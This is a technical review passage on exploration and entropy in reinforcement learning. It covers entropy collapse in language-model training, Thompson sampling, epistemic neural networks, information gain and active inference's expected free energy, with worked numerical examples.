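*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) derives a schedule for lowering T from the physics of slowly driven systems. A system whose settings change at a finite speed lags behind its equilibrium, and the lag requires extra work. For slow changes, this excess work is the squared speed times a "friction" that depends on the current settings, added up over time. The schedule that minimizes excess work therefore slows down where friction is high, by an argument about squared speed like the one behind Okanohara's speed limit.

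In reinforcement learning, the lag is how far the policy trails the best policy for the current temperature T. The friction is the sum of the correlations between the current reward and later rewards, so it is high when rewards fluctuate strongly and the fluctuations last. The resulting rule lowers T at a rate proportional to T² divided by the square root of the friction. If the friction stays the same, T falls a quarter as fast at T = 0.1 as at T = 0.2.

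Adamczyk and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated humanoid robot, starting from T = 0.2 and averaging five runs. The new rule led to more reward than soft actor-critic's automatic rule, which lowered T so quickly at first that the policy became almost deterministic, and then had to raise T again. The new rule has its own speed setting, but values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ gave similar results.

The experiment used only one environment, and the researchers leave broader tests to future work. The theory also assumes that T changes so slowly that the policy nearly keeps up, which may not hold early in training. The pseudocode contains an extra factor of T, which makes the cooling rate proportional to T³, so the experiment may have tested a slightly different schedule from the one derived in the theory.

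### Entropy loss in language models

Many developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The model writes a solution, the checker rewards it if the final answer is right, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. Researchers track the policy entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over positions.

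Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms, and entropy collapsed everywhere. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, it had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Across the runs, performance R followed the entropy H closely:

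$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

With a and b fitted on the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the next 200 steps with an error of about 1%. It also implies that R can be at most b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy H falls to zero. For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, R is 0.24 at H = 0.5 and can rise to at most 0.5.

Cui and colleagues trace the loss of entropy to a covariance. A small update changes the score (logit) of each token v by Δz(v), and the entropy then changes by approximately

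$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big),$$

where π(v) is the probability of the token. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, with an entropy of 0.500. Raising the score of the likely token by 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.022, and raising the score of the unlikely one by 0.1 increases it by about as much. Training mostly rewards tokens that the model already favoured, so the covariance stays positive and the entropy falls.

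They propose limiting the updates of the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by dropping them (Clip-Cov) or by adding a KL penalty to them (KL-Cov). *Recipe* (2025), their method's documentation in the training library verl, reports that entropy stayed over ten times higher with KL-Cov than in ordinary training. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

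The close fit does not prove that models gain performance by losing entropy. Entropy falls and performance rises during ordinary training, so some smooth curve will connect them even if neither causes the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by holding entropy near its starting level. Their entropy bonus switches on only when entropy drops below that level, and its weight grows until entropy recovers. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. Training that lost entropy also made the model more confident in its wrong answers and narrowed the gap in probability between right and wrong ones.

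A constant entropy bonus works less well, because a weight that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes entropy rise sharply. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this rise "entropy explosion". *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports earlier findings that sampling solutions at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

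*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that total entropy matters less than where the entropy lies. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, always by the same method, and otherwise gives one of eight wrong answers with equal probability. The entropy over complete solutions is log 2 + ½ log 8 ≈ 1.73. If the model learns to solve the problem every time, using four methods equally often, the entropy falls to log 4 ≈ 1.39, although the model now uses four correct methods instead of one.

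Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained using six methods, showed no consistent link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training. Its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO, a common baseline. With 64 tries per problem, however, the GTPO model solved only 89.6% at least once, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the untrained model. All the trained models used a narrower range of correct solution methods than the untrained ones.

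The same experiments support Cui and colleagues' covariance formula, which correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of 44 cases. But Yu and colleagues trained each model only once. In one run, Clip-Cov's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered.

Entropy can also rise during training. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained models to act as agents that do household tasks in a text game or shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, then rose sharply and subsided in repeated cycles. They attribute the rises to the network representing successful and failed attempts similarly, so that training against a failure also makes similar successes less likely. Probability then shifts to poor outputs, and the models repeated sentences and chose product features that did not exist. But the attempts also become more varied, which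 weakens this interference. The model then settles on successes it found while entropy was high, its attempts become similar again, and the cycle repeats. Adding a training term that separates the internal representations of successes and failures made training more stable.

Researchers still disagree about what causes entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on update clipping, network geometry and training dynamics, and adds one based on random errors that build up over many updates. A practical compromise is to intervene only when entropy loss does visible harm. *Long-MDR* (2026) treats a lasting fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. Training then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

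### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing one hypothesis from the learner's posterior in each round and taking the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose we know that option A pays off 60% of the time. Option B has paid off once in two tries, and we started with a uniform prior on its success rate. The posterior probability that B is better than A is 35%, so Thompson sampling tries B 35% of the time. If B has paid off 50 times in 100 tries, that probability is about 2%. The estimated success rate is 50% in both cases, so a Gibbs distribution over estimated rewards would try B equally often at a fixed temperature. Thompson sampling explores less as the posterior narrows, without a schedule for lowering the temperature.

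This works only if q really is a belief. Practitioners often approximate the posterior with an ensemble, then draw one network at random and act on its predictions. If the networks are made wider and disagree less, as in Kirsch's experiments, the learner explores less even though it has no more information.

### Why decisions need joint predictions

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, explain that such a model must distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. If a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck", this may mean that people disagree about the drawing, or that everyone would give the same label but the network hasn't learned which. We can tell these cases apart only by looking at the network's predictions for two labels together. If people disagree, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of ¼. If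 everyone would give the same label, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of ½.

Whether data can reduce our uncertainty can change the best decision. Suppose we must treat 100 patients, and an established drug cures 60% of them. A new drug has a 50% chance of curing the first patient. If its effect on each patient is an independent coin flip, trying it once lowers the expected number of cures from 60 to 59.9. If it instead cures either everyone or no one, we can try it once and then use the better drug for the other 99, which raises the expected number to 79.7.

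Osband and colleagues prove that a model can predict single labels almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. If its joint predictions are good enough, the decisions are nearly optimal. We therefore can't use the usual log loss for single labels to judge whether a model is fit for exploration.

Their epistemic neural networks take a random number or vector z as an extra input. Each fixed z gives one plausible set of predictions for all inputs, so drawing z at random amounts to drawing a hypothesis, as Thompson sampling requires. They add this to an existing network by attaching a small "epinet" that takes the network's internal features and z as inputs. Part of the epinet is random and never changes, so predictions vary with z before any training. The rest is trained so that the predictions fit the data for every z.

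On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that models with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions when used for Thompson sampling.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to training language models on human preferences. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and an epistemic network estimates how uncertain the reward model is. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to decide which pair to show next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched conventional training on 200,000.

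Part of this gain comes from updating the language model as the choices arrive, which conventional training does not do. Another large model simulated the human choices and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people. The predicted thousandfold gain at a million choices is an extrapolation.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) points out that Thompson sampling never takes an action known to be inferior just to gain information. Suppose one of ten doors hides a prize worth 1, and a directory shows which door it is, but reading the directory earns no reward. Thompson sampling never reads the directory and instead opens doors until it finds the prize, with 4.5 failures on average. Reading the directory would take only one round.

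Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy's information-directed sampling avoids this by minimising the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. Opening a door has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields 0.33 units of information, for a ratio of 2.5. Reading the directory has an expected regret of 1 and yields ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units, for a ratio of 0.43, so the method selects the directory.

### Entropy and information gain

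Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of a belief when we make an observation. If θ is the unknown quantity and y the observation,

$$I(\theta; y) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\theta\mid y]\big] = H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big].$$

The second form subtracts the randomness that would remain if we knew θ. The table applies it to three coins, each of which we expect to land heads with probability ½.

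| What we know about the coin | Entropy of the next flip | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.693 | 0 |
| It lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A flip of a coin we know is fair is as unpredictable as a flip can be, but it gives us no information about the coin. An agent that sought high-entropy outcomes would keep flipping it forever. The coin-flip labels in Young's example also give no information.

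The entropy term in F has a third meaning if q is a belief. For the 20%-or-80% coin, the initial belief has an entropy of 0.693. After one flip, the belief is 80–20 and its entropy is 0.500. At T = 0.1, this fall raises the entropy part of F by 0.019, whereas under information gain the same flip is worth 0.193.

A learner that minimises free energy still learns from new data, because the data change the losses and the minimising belief narrows as the evidence requires. The entropy term only prevents the belief from narrowing further than that. But F has no term for future observations, so minimising it can't determine which coin to flip. High entropy still matters for learning, because the information gain can't exceed the entropy of the current belief.

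### Expected free energy

Active inference, Karl Friston's theory of perception and action, puts information gain and goals into one quantity. An agent compares policies (plans of action) by their expected free energy. Let x be the hidden state of the world, y a future observation and p̃(y) a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, write the expected free energy of a policy u as

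$$G(u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y,x)}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid y,u)\,\tilde p(y)}\right],$$

where q(y, x) is what the agent expects to happen under that policy. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$G(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y,u)}{q(x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\tilde p(y)\big].$$

The first expectation is how much the agent expects to learn about x from the observation. The second is the goal value, which is higher when the agent expects the outcomes it prefers. A policy with a low G is therefore expected to yield information, preferred outcomes or both.

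Suppose an agent wants heads and expresses this as p̃ = 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. For any coin with an even chance of heads, the goal value is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1 ≈ −1.204. If x is the coin's bias, flipping the fair coin gives G = 1.204. Flipping the 20%-or-80% coin gives G = 1.204 − 0.193 = 1.011, so the agent prefers the coin it can learn about.

The information gain depends on what x stands for. If x is the face on which the coin lands, seeing it removes all uncertainty about x, so the information gain is 0.693 even for the fair coin. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this causes a problem in a standard form of active inference, where the agent sees the state of the world directly. The information gain about the state then equals the full entropy of what happens next, including pure chance. Agents with this term can keep choosing a worse action because its outcome is random, even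 if we give them the exact rules of their environment.

### The dispute over its derivation

Active inference starts from the claim that living things minimise variational free energy. Beren Millidge and colleagues argued in 2021 that G does not follow from applying this principle to the future, though many had expected it to. They showed that the most natural extension of variational free energy to the future discourages exploration, so the drive to explore must come from somewhere else.

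A variational free energy would have q(y, x) in the numerator, where G has only q(x). If we put q(y, x) there, and the agent's expectations follow its model of the world, the result is the KL divergence of the expected observations from the preferred ones. This is 0.511 for both the fair coin and the 20%-or-80% coin. G adds the average entropy of y once x is known, which is 0.693 for the fair coin and 0.500 for the other. The preference for the informative coin therefore comes entirely from this entropy term, which the variational free energy lacks.

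Théophile Champion and colleagues (2026) asked whether the various published formulas for G follow from a single definition. They found one that yields them all, but nobody has justified it from first principles, and it allows only some preferences over observations. Another definition has a justification but yields only two of the formulas.

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recover G by changing the model instead of the objective. They add a preference for desired states and three "epistemic priors", one of which favours policies that keep many future states possible. The ordinary variational free energy of this enlarged model is then the average G of the policies plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs move from the original model. Its minimiser is a Gibbs distribution over policies. If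 only G differs between the two coins, the agent flips the informative one 55% of the time and the fair one 45%.

This makes planning possible with standard inference software, which was one of the aims. It is weaker as a justification of G. The epistemic priors depend on q, the distribution the agent is still working out, so they are not fixed in advance. We could also obtain almost any cost by adding a factor of exp(−cost) to the model. The theorem shows that minimising G can be written as variational inference, but the reason to seek information still comes from the added priors.

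### How much curiosity is enough

G weighs information and goals in fixed proportions, and nothing in its derivation guarantees that these lead to good decisions. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, give a condition under which they do. Their agent chooses the action x with the highest score

$$\beta\, I(x) - \mathbb{E}[h(x)],$$

where I is the information gain, h ≥ 0 is an estimate of the cost, and β is the agent's "curiosity". They require that, in every round, β is large enough for at least one action to have a score of zero or more.

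Suppose one action has a loss of 0.1 and no information gain, while another has a loss of 0.3 and an information gain of 0.193. At β = 1, the scores are −0.1 and −0.107, so the agent takes the first action, learns nothing and faces the same choice forever. The condition requires β to be at least 0.3/0.193 ≈ 1.55. At β = 2, the second action scores 0.086 and the agent tries it.

The condition limits the total expected cost. If some action has a score of zero or more, the chosen action does too, so its expected cost is at most β times its information gain. On average, the information gains can't add up to more than the initial entropy of the belief, so the total expected cost is at most the largest β times that entropy. With ten equally likely hypotheses and β never above 2, the total is at most 2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6. Li, Parashar and colleagues use this to bound both the agent's regret and the time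 it needs to identify the true hypothesis.

The guarantee is weaker when costs never reach zero. If every action has an expected cost of at least 0.1, for example because outcomes are noisy, the total cost over 1,000 rounds is at least 100. The argument still holds, but it requires β to be at least 100/2.3 ≈ 43, and the bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The result about identifying the truth also assumes that, on average, wrong hypotheses predict higher costs than the true one for the actions the agent takes. This excludes cases in which a mistaken belief makes an action look better than it is.

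Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent with a fixed weight on information gain can permanently abandon the best action. Suppose the agent knows that action A succeeds 50% of the time but must estimate the success rate of action B, which is really 55%. After 25 tries, B may have succeeded only 11 times, for an estimate of 0.44. The information gain from another try is about 1/(2 × 25) = 0.02. With a weight of 1 on information gain, B's score is 0.44 + 0.02 = 0.46. This is below A's 0.50, so the agent chooses A from then on and never corrects its estimate of B.

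After N tries, the information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the typical error of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Taking the square root of the information gain makes the two shrink at the same rate. In the example, the square root is 0.14, which raises B's score to 0.58, so the agent tries B again. With this correction and suitable constants, regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

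When the goal stays the same, the corrected agent's regret bound is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an established method that adds a bonus based on uncertainty about the value of each action. The corrected agent has the advantage when someone chooses new goals after seeing its data, because information gain about how the world works does not depend on the goal. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is accurate for any goal fixed in advance but can fail for one chosen afterwards.
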